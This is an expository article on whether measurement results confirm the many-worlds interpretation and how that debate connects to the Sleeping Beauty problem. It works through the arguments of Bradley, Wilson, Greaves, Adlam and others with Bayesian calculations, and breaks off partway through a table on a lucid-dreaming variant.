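# Confirmation in branching Everett worlds and the Sleeping Beauty problem

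## What do a quantum measurement and Sleeping Beauty have in common?

Everettian quantum mechanics (EQM), better known as the many-worlds interpretation, is the theory that every possible result of a quantum measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality. The physicist Hugh Everett proposed it in 1957. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about probability, a woman wakes from a drugged sleep without knowing what day it is and has to decide how strongly to believe that a coin landed Heads. Philosophers began to compare the two in the 2000s because in both cases someone may not know their place in reality, such as which branch they are in or what day it is. The comparison bears on whether experiments could ever support EQM, since a theory in which every possible result occurs seems to fit whatever anyone sees.

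### Credence, confirmation and centred propositions

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, where 0 is certainty that something is false and 1 is certainty that it is true. Bayesians hold that credences should obey the laws of probability and should change by conditionalization: when a person learns some evidence E and nothing else, her new credence in a hypothesis H should equal her old credence in H given E, written P(H|E). Bayes' theorem gives its value:

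P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is her credence in the hypothesis before she gets the evidence, P(E|H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the probability of the evidence averaged over all the hypotheses she takes seriously.

Suppose a drawer holds two coins, one fair and one with Heads on both sides. Someone picks a coin blindly, tosses it and gets Heads. The two-headed coin was certain to land Heads and the fair coin had a probability of 1/2 of doing so, so the probability of Heads was 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. Credence that the coin is two-headed rises from 1/2 to (1 × 1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3. Heads therefore confirms that hypothesis in the standard sense, which Darren Bradley adopts in *Confirmation in a Branching World* (2011). In this sense, E confirms H when E is more probable if H is true than if H is false. Tails would have lowered the credence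 to 0. The average of the two possible later credences, weighted by their probabilities, is 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/2, the same as the initial credence. So nobody who conditionalizes can foresee that every possible result will raise her credence in the same hypothesis.

The credence rises more when the evidence is surprising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates this with the eclipse of May 29, 1919, when astronomers observed an effect that Einstein had predicted and other physicists had not expected. Bayes' theorem divides by P(E), the probability of the evidence, which is small when the evidence is surprising.

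Most evidence in science concerns what the world is like. Some evidence concerns only where in the world one is, and philosophers express it with centred propositions, such as "I am in London" or "today is Monday". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* retells John Perry's example of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but still does not know who or where he is. Bradley borrows a purer case from David Lewis, in which two gods know every uncentred fact about their world but neither knows which god he is.

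### A measurement whose result nobody has seen

Some particles have a property called spin, and measuring it along a chosen direction gives one of two results, Up or Down. Before the measurement, the particle can be in a superposition, a combination of Up and Down in which each has a number called its amplitude. In ordinary quantum theory, the probability of a result is the square of the size of its amplitude, which is known as the Born rule. If both amplitudes are 1/√2, each result has a probability of 1/2.

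Branching results from applying the same physics to the observer. David Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, explains this with Schrödinger's cat, and the same reasoning applies to spin. An observer who looks at a particle that is definitely Up sees Up, and if it is definitely Down, she sees Down. The basic equation of quantum theory is deterministic and preserves superpositions, so an observer who looks at a superposed particle enters a superposition too. In one part the particle is Up and she sees Up, and in the other it is Down and she sees Down. These parts, which then develop without disturbing each other, are the branches, or worlds, of EQM.

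Quantum mechanics assigns each branch a weight, which equals the probability that ordinary quantum theory gives to the result on that branch. For Everettians, the Born rule becomes the rule that credences should match branch weights. If an Up branch has weight 9/10 and a Down branch 1/10, an observer who has not yet looked should be nine-tenths confident that hers is an Up branch, even though both exist. Observers cannot set their credences by counting branches instead, because there is no definite number of branches. Wallace points out that a more detailed description can turn 100 branches into 10,000. Why weight should guide belief has long been disputed, and Bradley himself calls weight "a rather mysterious entity". The arguments that follow need only the easy case of two branches with equal weight.

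The rival is a stochastic theory (ST), on which there is one world and a single result occurs by chance. Physicists have built theories of this kind, called dynamical-collapse theories, which replace the deterministic equation with a partly random process. Wallace argues that none of them yet reproduces more than a fraction of what quantum mechanics predicts. If he is right, we have reason to start with a low credence in ST, but it is still an open question whether the reading on one detector, which both theories allow, should change that credence.

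In *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty* (2014), Alastair Wilson invents a character called Wombat who, in the case "Quantum Wombat", has just measured a spin but has not yet looked at the result. If EQM is true, there are now two observers on branches of equal weight, and one will see Up and the other Down. If ST is true, there is one observer, who will see Up or Down with equal probability. Wombat does not know which theory is true. Suppose he begins with a credence of 1/2 in each, as Bradley assumes in *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty: Reply to Wilson* (2015).

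The case requires a delay between the measurement and Wombat's look at the result. Before the measurement, he knows exactly where he is, on a branch that contains no result. The measurement has to happen before he can wonder whether "Up occurs in this branch" is true.

### Beauty's three possible awakenings

Adam Elga brought the Sleeping Beauty problem to philosophers' attention in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000). He credits the name to Robert Stalnaker, who had come across such examples in unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff.

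On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands Heads, they wake her briefly on Monday and then let her sleep until the experiment is over. If it lands Tails, they wake her briefly on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. All the awakenings feel the same to her. She knows the whole procedure in advance and reasons perfectly. When she wakes, what should her credence in Heads be?

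She can be in one of three situations, and the two main answers distribute her credence over them as follows.

| Situation on waking | Halfers | Thirders |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and it is Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, and it is Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, and it is Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Halfers reason that Beauty was sure on Sunday that she would wake, so she learns nothing new when she wakes and her credence in Heads should stay at 1/2. Thirders point out that if the researchers ran the experiment many times, about a third of her awakenings would follow Heads.

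Halfers and thirders agree that Beauty's credence in Heads on Sunday is 1/2, and that Monday and Tuesday are equally likely if the coin landed Tails. They disagree about the Heads awakening, which halfers consider twice as likely as each Tails awakening and thirders consider equally likely. Elga, a thirder, argued for three equal credences from the known chance of the coin, not just by counting possibilities. David Lewis replied to him in 2001 with a defence of 1/2.

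Thirders have long outnumbered halfers. In *A thirder and an Everettian* (2009), David Papineau and Víctor Durà-Vilà listed ten thirder publications and could find only one definite halfer in print, David Lewis. The halfer position still has defenders, partly because of the quantum connection. In *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), Jiaxuan Zhang defends 1/2 for both the ordinary coin and a quantum version of the experiment.

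### The two cases side by side

Wilson describes both puzzles in terms of a "location of observation", which is a person having a certain experience at a certain place and time and, if EQM is true, on a certain branch. In each puzzle, there is one such location under one hypothesis and two under the other.

| | Quantum Wombat | Sleeping Beauty |
|---|---|---|
| One location of observation | ST: a single branch, with Up or Down | Heads: Monday |
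| Two locations of observation | EQM: an Up branch and a Down branch | Tails: Monday and Tuesday |
| Unknown fact about the world | Whether ST or EQM is true | Whether the coin landed Heads or Tails |
| Unknown fact about oneself | Which branch this is, if EQM is true | Which day this is, if the coin landed Tails |
| Why the locations are cut off from each other | Branches do not interact | The drug erases Monday's memory |

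The analogy is imperfect because the single Heads awakening always falls on a Monday, whereas the single result under ST may be Up or Down. Bradley removes this difference by having the researchers show Beauty coloured paper each time she wakes.

The candidate answers also match. Once Wombat sees the result, say Up, his credence in ST might stay at 1/2 or fall to 1/3. It falls if he uses naive conditionalization, which takes his evidence to be only that Up occurs in some branch. EQM is then like the two-headed coin in the drawer. The evidence was certain given EQM but had only an even chance given ST, so his credence in EQM rises to 2/3.

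### Peter Lewis's second coin

In *Quantum Sleeping Beauty* (2007), Peter Lewis (not David Lewis, who defended 1/2) used the resemblance to argue that anyone who accepts EQM must be a halfer. He starts with a simplified experiment with no coin, in which the researchers tell Beauty on Sunday that they will wake her on both days and erase her memory in between. He compares this to an Everettian measurement. In both cases, the earlier person's mental life continues into two later ones, neither of which has access to the other's experiences. Beauty wakes not knowing the day, and a blindfolded observer after the measurement does not know the result on her branch. Each should assign 1/2 to either possibility.

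Before the event, though, the two cases are usually treated differently. On Sunday Beauty is certain that she will wake on Monday and on Tuesday. The observer about to measure a spin is supposed to have a credence of 1/2 in "I will see Up", although her own theory implies that someone continuous with her will certainly see it. Peter Lewis could find no good reason for the difference and asked what would follow from treating the cases alike. Suppose the observer copies Beauty and assigns 1 to seeing Up and 1 to seeing Down. Then EQM no longer yields the Born rule probabilities before a measurement, which are the empirical core of quantum mechanics. An Everettian cannot accept that, so Beauty has to copy the observer and treat waking on both days just as if a chance process would pick one of them.

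Put back into the full problem, this turns Tails into a second toss. A first coin decides between Heads and Tails, and if it lands Tails, a second fair coin decides whether Beauty wakes on Monday or on Tuesday. The probabilities are then:

- Heads, waking on Monday: 1/2
- Tails, then Monday: 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4
- Tails, then Tuesday: 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

These are the halfer's numbers. In the two-coin experiment Beauty wakes exactly once whatever happens, so Tails brings no extra awakenings that could count in its favour.

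Everettians disagree about what a credence of 1/2 means before a measurement. Some say the observer is uncertain what she will see, and others say the number only measures how much she cares about each of her successors. Peter Lewis replies that on every such account she must act as an uncertain person would. For Beauty, that includes accepting a bet on Heads at even odds when she wakes.

He thought this counted against EQM because most philosophers who had studied Sleeping Beauty answered 1/3. If 1/3 is right and EQM requires 1/2, EQM is false. The strength of this argument depends on how firmly one holds the thirder answer, and someone with strong reasons to believe EQM could reject 1/3 instead. Zhang accepts the two-coin treatment but does not count it against EQM, since he thinks 1/2 is correct anyway. The argument also assumes that days and branches do not differ in any relevant way,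 and Papineau and Durà-Vilà immediately objected that they do.

### The exchange between Bradley and Wilson

In Peter Lewis's comparison, the observer already believes EQM, and the two branches of her measurement correspond to the two awakenings after Tails. Bradley, in a paper published online in 2010 and in print in 2011, widened the comparison to include the rival theories themselves, with ST corresponding to Heads and EQM to Tails. He agreed with Peter Lewis that Everettians must be halfers and thought this was good news for them. He also raised a problem for thirders. A thirder's credence in Tails rises merely because Beauty wakes, so by parallel reasoning credence in EQM should rise merely because a measurement has taken place. The two authors call a rise that comes from branching alone, or from seeing any result whatever, easy or automatic confirmation.

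Wilson answered in 2014 and Bradley replied in 2015, all in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*. By then three claims were at stake:

- Measurement results do not automatically confirm EQM, provided one takes account of how an observer comes to see one branch rather than another.
- Halfers are right about Sleeping Beauty.
- Anyone who answers 1/3 must also accept easy confirmation of EQM.

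Bradley holds all three. Wilson agrees with him about measurement results, but argues that Beauty should answer 1/3 and that she can do so without giving EQM unwarranted support.

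## Does every measurement result count as evidence for many worlds?

Under naive conditionalization, learning that "Up occurs in some branch" raises Wombat's credence in EQM from 1/2 to 2/3. If he sees Down instead, learning that "Down occurs in some branch" also raises it to 2/3. Wombat can therefore foresee that his credence will rise whatever he sees, which should be impossible for someone who conditionalizes. This happens because both statements are true if EQM is true, whereas Heads and Tails exclude each other. Wombat's credence in each statement before the measurement is 3/4, so the two credences add up to 3/2.

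Every further result with two equally likely outcomes doubles the odds in favour of EQM. Someone who begins with a credence of one in a million and sees twenty such results multiplies the odds by 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, and ends with a credence of about 0.51. Sixty-seven such results would raise even a credence of 10⁻²⁰ above 1/2. Wilson argues that branching happens so often that only an arbitrarily low starting credence would keep EQM from becoming probable, which amounts to ruling out EQM in advance.

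She would not need a laboratory either. If quantum chances have some influence on whether it rains, then rain was certain to occur in some branch according to EQM but less than certain according to ST. Bradley remarks that the Ancients could have found overwhelming evidence for many worlds "merely by realizing it was a logical possibility and observing the weather".

Hilary Greaves, in *On the Everettian epistemic problem* (2007), rejected naive conditionalization because of such consequences. She pointed out that they are a problem for everyone, since anybody who gives a branching theory any credence at all would have to keep lowering their credence in one-world theories. The rule is also useless for choosing between branching theories, because a theory that gives Up a weight of 9/10 and one that gives it 1/10 both make it certain that Up occurs somewhere. Bradley agreed with Greaves but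 wanted to know where the reasoning goes wrong, because without a diagnosis any replacement looks ad hoc.

### How the ball came out of the urn

Bradley's answer comes from sampling. In an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington, every fish in a catch is longer than six inches, which seems to support the hypothesis that every fish in the lake is too. The catch no longer supports that hypothesis once we learn that the net lets anything shorter escape through its holes. Bradley builds a simpler example to match the quantum case.

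Suppose a fair coin decides what goes into an urn. After Tails, the urn holds one big ball and one small ball. After Heads, it holds a single ball, and a second fair coin decides whether it is big or small. Someone takes out one ball, and it is small. She has learned that the urn contained a small ball, which was certain after Tails and had a probability of 1/2 after Heads. Whether this supports Tails depends on how the ball was selected.

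Suppose the ball came through a hole too narrow for big balls. If the urn contained a small ball, one was then bound to come out. Bradley calls such a procedure biased towards smallness. Her evidence had a probability of 1 if the coin landed Tails and 1/2 if it landed Heads, so her credence in Tails rises from 1/2 to 2/3. But she could have found evidence for Heads instead. If she had shaken the urn and nothing had come out, it could not have contained a small ball, so the coin must have landed Heads.

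With a wide hole, every ball in the urn has an equal chance of coming out, so the procedure is random. The probability that a small ball comes out is 1/2 after Tails and also 1/2 after Heads, when the only ball is as likely to be small as big. Seeing a small ball therefore doesn't change her credence in Tails, even though she has again learned that the urn contained one.

Bayesians usually assume that a person learns E whenever E is true. This is harmless if she is about to look at the only die on the table, since she will see a six if it shows one. If there are many dice and she will see only some of them, she may miss a six. Naive conditionalization likewise assumes that an observer learns of a result whenever it occurs on some branch, although each observer sees only one branch.

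### Seeing one branch

After the measurement, Wombat's evidence is the centred proposition "Up occurs in this branch". Bradley adds the procedure by which Wombat learns this, so the full evidence becomes "I learn that Up occurs in this branch by a random procedure", or by a biased one. Bradley (2012) explains in *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief* that the procedure is a metaphor for how likely the observer should think it is, on each theory, that he will be the one who sees Up.

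If ST is true, only one result occurs, and the probability that it is Up is 1/2. If EQM is true, the probability of seeing Up depends on the procedure. To illustrate a bias towards Up, Bradley imagines that only Up branches can support life, so an observer is sure to find himself on an Up branch if one exists. The table assumes an initial credence of 1/2 in EQM.

| Procedure | Result seen | Probability if EQM is true | Probability if ST is true | New credence in EQM |
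|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased towards Up | Up | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Biased towards Up | Down | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Random | Up or Down | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Naive conditionalization | Up or Down | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The last row would require a procedure biased towards both Up and Down, so that if EQM were true, Wombat would be certain to see Up and certain to see Down. But he is on one branch and sees one result, so the two probabilities have to add up to 1.

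This holds for every procedure, including those that fall between bias and randomness. Let q be the probability that Wombat sees Up if EQM is true. Seeing Up changes his credence in EQM from 1/2 to q/(q + 1/2), and seeing Down changes it to (1 − q)/(3/2 − q). If q is above 1/2, Up supports EQM and Down counts against it. If q is below 1/2, the reverse is true. Both results cannot support EQM for any value of q.

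One might object that "this branch" refers to the Up branch, so Up was certain to occur in it. Bradley replies that the probabilities here are degrees of belief, and Wombat does not know which branch "this" refers to until he looks.

### Why should the probability be one half?

q has to be exactly 1/2 for the results to favour neither EQM nor ST. Wilson noticed that Bradley moves from "not biased both ways" to "random" without an argument. The procedure might be biased towards Up alone. If it selected Up with a probability of 0.99, seeing Up would raise Wombat's credence in EQM to about 0.66, and seeing Down would cut it to about 0.02.

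Wilson fills the gap with a symmetry argument. When the two branches have equal weight, the physical situation is symmetric between Up and Down, and no fact could explain why Wombat should see one rather than the other, so any value of q except 1/2 would be arbitrary. Bradley hints at this when he says Up branches are just as hospitable to life as Down branches.

Bradley's main support for randomness, though, is the restricted principle of indifference, which Adam Elga defended in 2004. Under this principle, a person should give equal credence to two locations if they belong to the same possible world and the people there cannot tell their situations apart. The principle does not apply to locations in different possible worlds, so it does not by itself make Beauty's three awakenings equally likely.

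Elga argues for it with a man named Al. Scientists toss a fair coin. After Heads, they wake Al. After Tails, they leave Al in a coma and wake an exact duplicate. Whoever wakes cannot tell which of the two he is and has learned nothing about the coin, so his credence in Heads should be 1/2. Now change the experiment so that both wake, however the coin lands, and let a be the credence of each that he is Al. If one of them learns that either the coin landed Heads and he is Al, or it landed Tails and he is the duplicate, his credence in Heads becomes

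(1/2 × a) / (1/2 × a + 1/2 × (1 − a)) = a

He now knows exactly what the person who woke in the first experiment knew. That person's credence in Heads was 1/2, so a must be 1/2.

Brian Weatherson objected that Al's credence in Heads need not stay at 1/2 when he wakes. Al might get evidence from how he feels, or his credence might reasonably become less precise. Bradley answers that the duplicate would feel the same, so no feeling can favour Heads, and that Al knows as much about the coin as he did before. Weatherson added that having no reason to change a credence is different from having a reason to keep it. Bradley replies that the coin's known chance gives Al a reason to keep his.

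### Branches of unequal weight

Even if Elga's argument succeeds, the principle is, in Wilson's words, "a poisoned chalice for Everettians", because it takes no account of branch weight. Suppose Up has weight 0.9 according to EQM and chance 0.9 according to ST. Before they look at the result, the observers on the Up and Down branches cannot tell their situations apart, so the principle gives each branch a credence of 1/2, whereas the Born rule requires 0.9 for Up and 0.1 for Down.

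If Wombat counts the branches equally, seeing Up has a probability of 0.5 on EQM and 0.9 on ST. Seeing Up would then lower his credence in EQM from 1/2 to 0.5/1.4, or about 0.36, while seeing Down would raise it to 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. Ten measurements with nine Ups and one Down, which is what ordinary quantum theory would lead us to expect, would lower his credence from 1/2 to about 0.025, so everyday laboratory data would refute EQM. If Wombat uses the weights, both theories give Up a probability of 0.9 and his credence stays at 1/2.

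Bradley's 2011 paper avoids the clash by considering only equal weights. In *Four Problems*, he lets credences follow the weights, so he needs no principle of indifference, and works through a case in which Up has a weight of 70 percent. In his reply to Wilson, he refers back to this solution and admits that the earlier argument had "a squishy bit". Using the weights gives the right numbers, but it assumes that Wombat should be 70 percent confident of being on a branch because that branch has a weight of 70 percent. Bradley leaves Everettians to justify that step, which he calls a central problem for them.

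### Greaves's update from before the branching

Greaves offers a justification that starts before the measurement. At that point, Wombat knows where he is and, if EQM is true, that both results will occur. He has no credence in "Up occurs in this branch" to update. But he might have to choose between a disaster on the Up branch and one on the Down branch, and so decide how much his successors on each branch matter to him. Greaves calls this his caring measure. She relies on arguments by the physicist David Deutsch and by Wallace that a rational person would set this measure equal to branch weight.

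She multiplies the credence in EQM by the caring measure for each result, treats these products, called "quasi-credences", as ordinary probabilities, and conditionalizes on the result. Bradley and Wilson call this rule quasi-conditionalization. Suppose Wombat divides his credence equally between EQM, which gives Up a weight of 0.9, and a non-quantum theory that gives it a chance of 0.5. His quasi-credence in "EQM and Up" is 0.45, and his credence in "the other theory and Up" is 0.25. Seeing Up raises his credence in EQM from 1/2 to 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64, while seeing Down lowers it to 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17. EQM gains and loses support just as a one-world version of quantum mechanics would.

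Greaves defends the rule by adapting standard arguments for conditionalization. One is that a person who planned to update in any other way would accept a series of bets, each of which she considered fair, that together guaranteed a loss.

Greaves herself asks why the amount that someone cared about a branch yesterday should determine what a person on that branch believes today, and she notes that this objection is even more pressing for measurements made before the believer was born. She replies that after a measurement a person is really uncertain about which branch she is on, and can match her credences to the weights directly. The argument from before the measurement then serves as a check that the points of view before and after it do not conflict.

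For results already obtained, this brings Greaves close to Bradley, who considers the two approaches compatible. Wilson thinks Everettians can do without quasi-credences when they assess past results. Greaves's rule still has an advantage if an observer sees the result at the moment of branching, because it does not depend on a period when she is unsure which branch she is on.

### Can learning where one is support a theory of the world?

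Bradley and Greaves assume that seeing a result on one's own branch can bear on whether EQM is true. Emily Adlam (2014), in *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation*, denies this. She argues that if EQM is true, someone who sees a result learns only where she is. According to the Relevance-Limiting Thesis, learning only where one is should never change one's credences about what the world is like. So no result could give anyone a reason to raise her credence in EQM relative to another theory that allows the same result.

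Everettians can hardly object to the first premise, since Wallace himself holds that almost all our beliefs, except those about fundamental physics, concern our location in a branching reality. But Wombat does not know whether EQM is true. When he sees Up, he learns something about the world, because he can rule out the possibility that ST is true and the single result was Down. Adlam concedes that results carry such information if the world does not branch, and concludes that we cannot tell whether we have learned anything about the world. Wombat still has to respond to what he sees. As Greaves points out, he cannot respond one way if ST is true and another if EQM is true, because the two situations look the same to him.

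Adlam's preferred kind of updating does not help Wombat. It first assigns credences to possible worlds, then divides each world's share among the locations in it. Wombat starts with 1/4 in ST with Up, 1/4 in ST with Down and 1/2 in EQM. Seeing Up eliminates only ST with Down. If he rescales the rest, he is again using naive conditionalization, and his credence in EQM rises to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. Seeing Down would also have raised it to 2/3.

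She also argues that rules which violate the thesis inflate some credences. If each new copy of a person adds a further share of credence, the credence that one is being repeatedly copied grows towards certainty. A credence of 1/100 would pass 1/2 once there were a hundred copies. Adlam makes the same objection to Greaves's rule, but it does not apply there, because the weights of all the branches add up to 1. Under that rule, the total credence in EQM is the same with two branches as with two million.

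Her objection is stronger when two branching theories compete. If one gives Up a weight of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.5, both contain an Up branch and a Down branch, so seeing Up rules out neither possible world. Greaves's rule raises credence in the first theory from 0.5 to 0.64, whereas the Relevance-Limiting Thesis leaves it at 0.5. The dispute then depends on whether an observer must expect one branch more than another because of their weights.

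*Against Self-Location* (Adlam 2024) argues that reason does not require any particular credences when uncertainty is purely self-locating, that is, when all the possibilities belong to a single world. The two branches are such possibilities if EQM is true, and no process places an observer on one rather than the other. By contrast, a person who wakes without knowing the time is also uncertain about the world, since her body might have slept for six hours or for seven, and a physical process settled which. A die's symmetry matters because it belongs to the process that selects a number. The process that creates the branches may be just as symmetrical, but it does not select one of them for Wombat, which undercuts Wilson's repair. Adlam rejects Elga's argument for a similar reason, since the coin settles who wakes in his first experiment, but nothing in the second settles which of the two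 men one is.

If she is right, q can take any value from 0 to 1, and seeing Up could move a credence of 1/2 in EQM to anything from 0 to 2/3. Automatic confirmation would remain impossible, because no value of q makes both results support EQM. But we could no longer claim that the results leave EQM and ST level, or expect to confirm EQM by experiment. Greaves answers that believers in chance accept without argument that credence should match known chance, so demanding more of Everettians is a double standard. Adlam replies in her earlier paper that ordinary probabilities have a built-in connection to truth that branch weights lack. Those who think that some value of q is required agree on 1/2 in the equal-weight case, because symmetry, indifference and branch weight all give that value.

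## Does the same reasoning show that Beauty should answer one half?

When Wombat sees Up, the result favours neither theory, because each gives it a probability of 1/2. Bradley argues that Beauty's evidence about the coin is neutral in the same way. He uses a version of her experiment called Technicolour Beauty, in which the researchers show her a red or blue piece of paper shortly after she wakes.

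After Heads, another fair coin decides which colour she sees on Monday, her only awakening. After Tails, she sees red on one day and blue on the other, and another fair coin decides the order. Bradley's reply to Wilson adds the coin for the order because Wilson's paper mistakenly always put red on Monday after Tails. In that version Beauty could see red only on Monday, so she would know the day when she saw red. Monday's colour would also depend on the main coin, so the researchers would have to toss that coin before Monday. In the corrected version they can toss it on Monday night.

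### What the coloured paper adds

Bradley draws a thirder argument from Michael Titelbaum's 2008 work. The colored paper lets Beauty refer to a single day as "the red paper day" without knowing which day it is, whereas she would otherwise have no expression that picks out one day when she wakes. Suppose she sees red and takes her evidence to be that red paper appears at some awakening. This was certain if the coin landed Tails and had a probability of 1/2 if it landed Heads, so her credence in Heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

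Bradley notes that Titelbaum does not put the argument this way, although Titelbaum's formal treatment uses the same probabilities for red paper. Blue paper would also have lowered Beauty's credence to 1/3, so the argument again uses naive conditionalization, with colours in place of spins.

Bradley replies that Beauty has learned the stronger fact that today is a red paper day. If the coin landed Heads, the probability of this was 1/2. If it landed Tails, she is awake on one red day and one blue day and has no reason to think that today is the red one, so the probability is again 1/2. As with the branches, no selection procedure could make both colours count in favour of Tails.

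Wilson accepts all this but points out how little follows. Let h be Beauty's credence in Heads after she wakes and before she sees the paper. Seeing red changes it to

(h × 1/2) / (h × 1/2 + (1 − h) × 1/2) = h

Seeing the paper doesn't change Beauty's credence, whatever h was, so a halfer can keep 1/2 and a thirder can keep 1/3. Bradley's argument refutes only someone who wakes with a credence of 1/2 and drops to 1/3 on seeing anything she was not bound to see, such as red paper or a pattern of clouds outside the window. Before she sees the paper, Beauty faces the original Sleeping Beauty problem, and Bradley still has to show that waking leaves her Sunday credence unchanged.

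### Elga's argument and Wilson's version of it

Wilson's own argument for 1/3 comes from Elga. It starts from the Principal Principle, David Lewis's rule that credence should match known objective chance unless one has inadmissible evidence. Evidence is inadmissible if it justifies a credence different from the chance. A reliable report that a fair coin has landed Tails is an example.

Elga has the researchers toss the coin on Monday night. They wake Beauty on Monday in any case, so they do not need the result until Tuesday morning, and he argues that her credence on waking should not depend on when they toss. Writing Cr for that credence, the argument runs:

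- If it is Monday, the toss is still to come and Heads has a chance of 1/2. So Cr(Heads | Monday) = 1/2, which means that "Heads and Monday" and "Tails and Monday" get equal credence.
- If it is Tuesday, the coin has landed Tails. So Cr(Heads | Tuesday) = 0.
- If the coin lands Tails, the two awakenings feel the same, so "Tails and Monday" and "Tails and Tuesday" get equal credence.

The three possible situations therefore get equal credence, and each gets 1/3.

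If the claims about Heads on Monday and on Tuesday are right, the halfer answer is wrong. Together they imply that Cr(Heads) is half of Cr(Monday), so Cr(Heads) is less than 1/2 as long as Beauty thinks it might be Tuesday. The equal treatment of the Tails awakenings is needed only to determine the exact figure. If her credence in Tuesday given Tails were just 10 percent, her credence in Heads would be 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47.

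Elga argues that Beauty's credence should change when she wakes, even though she knew on Sunday that she would wake. He agrees that she learns nothing new about the world, and the drug has not yet affected her when she wakes on Monday. He says her credence changes because her own position in time has become relevant to the coin toss. If she had been unsure on Sunday whether it was 1:01 or 1:02, the answer would have been irrelevant to the toss, but after she wakes, whether it is Monday or Tuesday is highly relevant. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person can foresee a change in her own credence without expecting any new information or any lapse in her reasoning. This contradicts Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle, under which such a person should adopt the later credence now.

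In Wilson's version, Beauty loses evidence overnight. Most people who go to sleep on a Sunday replace the belief "today is Sunday" with "today is Monday" when they wake, but Beauty wakes without knowing what day it is. To connect this loss with the coin, Wilson defines a proposition as effectively chancy for someone if it is or was a matter of chance and she has no evidence about it that is or might be inadmissible. After an ordinary toss, the result remains effectively chancy for someone until she looks at the coin.

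On Sunday the result of the toss is effectively chancy for Beauty. When she wakes, it might be Tuesday, in which case her being awake today guarantees Tails. She can no longer rule out that she has inadmissible evidence, so the Principal Principle no longer requires her credence in Heads to be 1/2. She has such evidence only if the coin landed Tails, so her credence should shift towards Tails. If she then learns that it is Monday, the toss becomes effectively chancy for her again and her credence in Heads returns to 1/2.

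Effective chanciness explains why Beauty may abandon 1/2, but 1/3 still comes from Elga's calculation. That calculation depends on the claim that Cr(Heads | Monday) is 1/2, which Bradley denies.

### Is "today is Monday" evidence about the coin?

A halfer wakes with a credence of 1/2 in "Heads and Monday" and 1/4 in each of "Tails and Monday" and "Tails and Tuesday". If she learns that it is Monday, she rules out "Tails and Tuesday", and her credence in Heads rises to (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3. If the toss takes place on Monday night, she is then two-thirds confident that a fair coin that hasn't been tossed yet will land Heads. David Lewis accepted this consequence, but Wilson calls it "crazy".

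Halfers could restrict the answer 1/2 to the case where the coin is tossed on Sunday, and answer 1/3 when it is tossed on Monday night. Wilson objects that Beauty would then bet differently on a toss she knows to be fair, depending only on whether it is past or future. He also asks what she should do if the toss happens at some unknown moment in the first ten minutes of Monday's awakening.

Bradley accepts the 2/3 and argues that "today is Monday" is inadmissible evidence. Wilson had assumed that nobody can have such evidence about a future toss without precognition or some other form of backwards causation. Bradley thinks Beauty can, and compares her evidence to that from a crystal ball that shows a picture of Heads whenever a coin is going to land Heads and stays blank whenever it is going to land Tails. If the ball stays blank, your credence in Heads should not remain 1/2, because you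 might have seen the picture. Similarly, Bradley argues, Beauty might have learned that it was Tuesday, which would have proved Tails, so learning that it is Monday must count in favour of Heads.

The ball he describes makes Tails certain when it stays blank, so it illustrates only the general point that missing evidence can be evidence. A ball that matched Beauty's numbers would show Tails half the time when the coin was going to land Tails, and otherwise stay blank. A blank ball would then raise the credence in Heads to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. But this ball would still foresee the toss, and Wilson says inadmissible evidence about the future requires such foresight. No comparable process links the day of Beauty's awakening to a toss that has not happened.

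Thirders can also accept the general point. They agree that learning it is Monday supports Heads, because it raises their credence from 1/3 to 1/2. Learning this raises Beauty's credence above the known chance only if she started at 1/2, which is what the two sides dispute. Bradley uses the crystal ball to make the 2/3 seem less strange, not to prove it, and says that neither side has a conclusive argument.

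A related case shows that thirders cannot always match their credences to chances either. In *Sleeping Beauty is testing a hypothesis*, Wolfgang Schwarz imagines that the researchers toss a fair coin before Beauty wakes on Monday. If it lands Tails, they erase her memory that night and toss again on Tuesday. "Today's toss landed Tails" implies that Monday's toss did too, but Monday's toss could have landed Tails and today's Heads. Beauty's credences in the two statements therefore have to differ, although each toss had a chance of 1/2. A halfer gives 1/2 to Tails on Monday's toss and 3/8 to Tails on today's toss, while a thirder gives them 2/3 and 1/2. The thirder can more easily explain the mismatch, because it might be Tuesday, in which case Beauty is awake only because Monday's toss landed Tails. The halfer's credence of 2/3 in the original case concerns a toss that Beauty knows is still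 to come.

Double halfers, such as Nick Bostrom and Christopher Meacham, hold that Beauty's credence in Heads should be 1/2 both when she wakes and after she learns that it is Monday. They avoid the odd prediction but have to give up ordinary conditionalization. When Beauty rules out "Tails and Tuesday", they must move all of her 1/4 credence in it to "Tails and Monday" instead of dividing it between "Tails and Monday" and Heads in proportion to her credences in them.

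### What if Beauty dreams?

Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, argues against halfers who, like David Lewis and Bradley, do conditionalize on learning that it is Monday. Suppose that Beauty has a lucid dream early on Monday and again early on Tuesday, in which she knows she is dreaming and can reason normally. Suppose also that the researchers erase her memory on Monday night however the coin lands, as in Bradley's versions of the experiment. She has the dream whichever way the coin lands, so she learns nothing about the toss from it, and she cannot tell which day it is while she is dreaming. When the researchers wake her, she can rule out "Heads and Tuesday".

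| Situation | Credence while dreaming | Credence after waking |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and it is Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads, and it is Tuesday | 1/4 | 0 |
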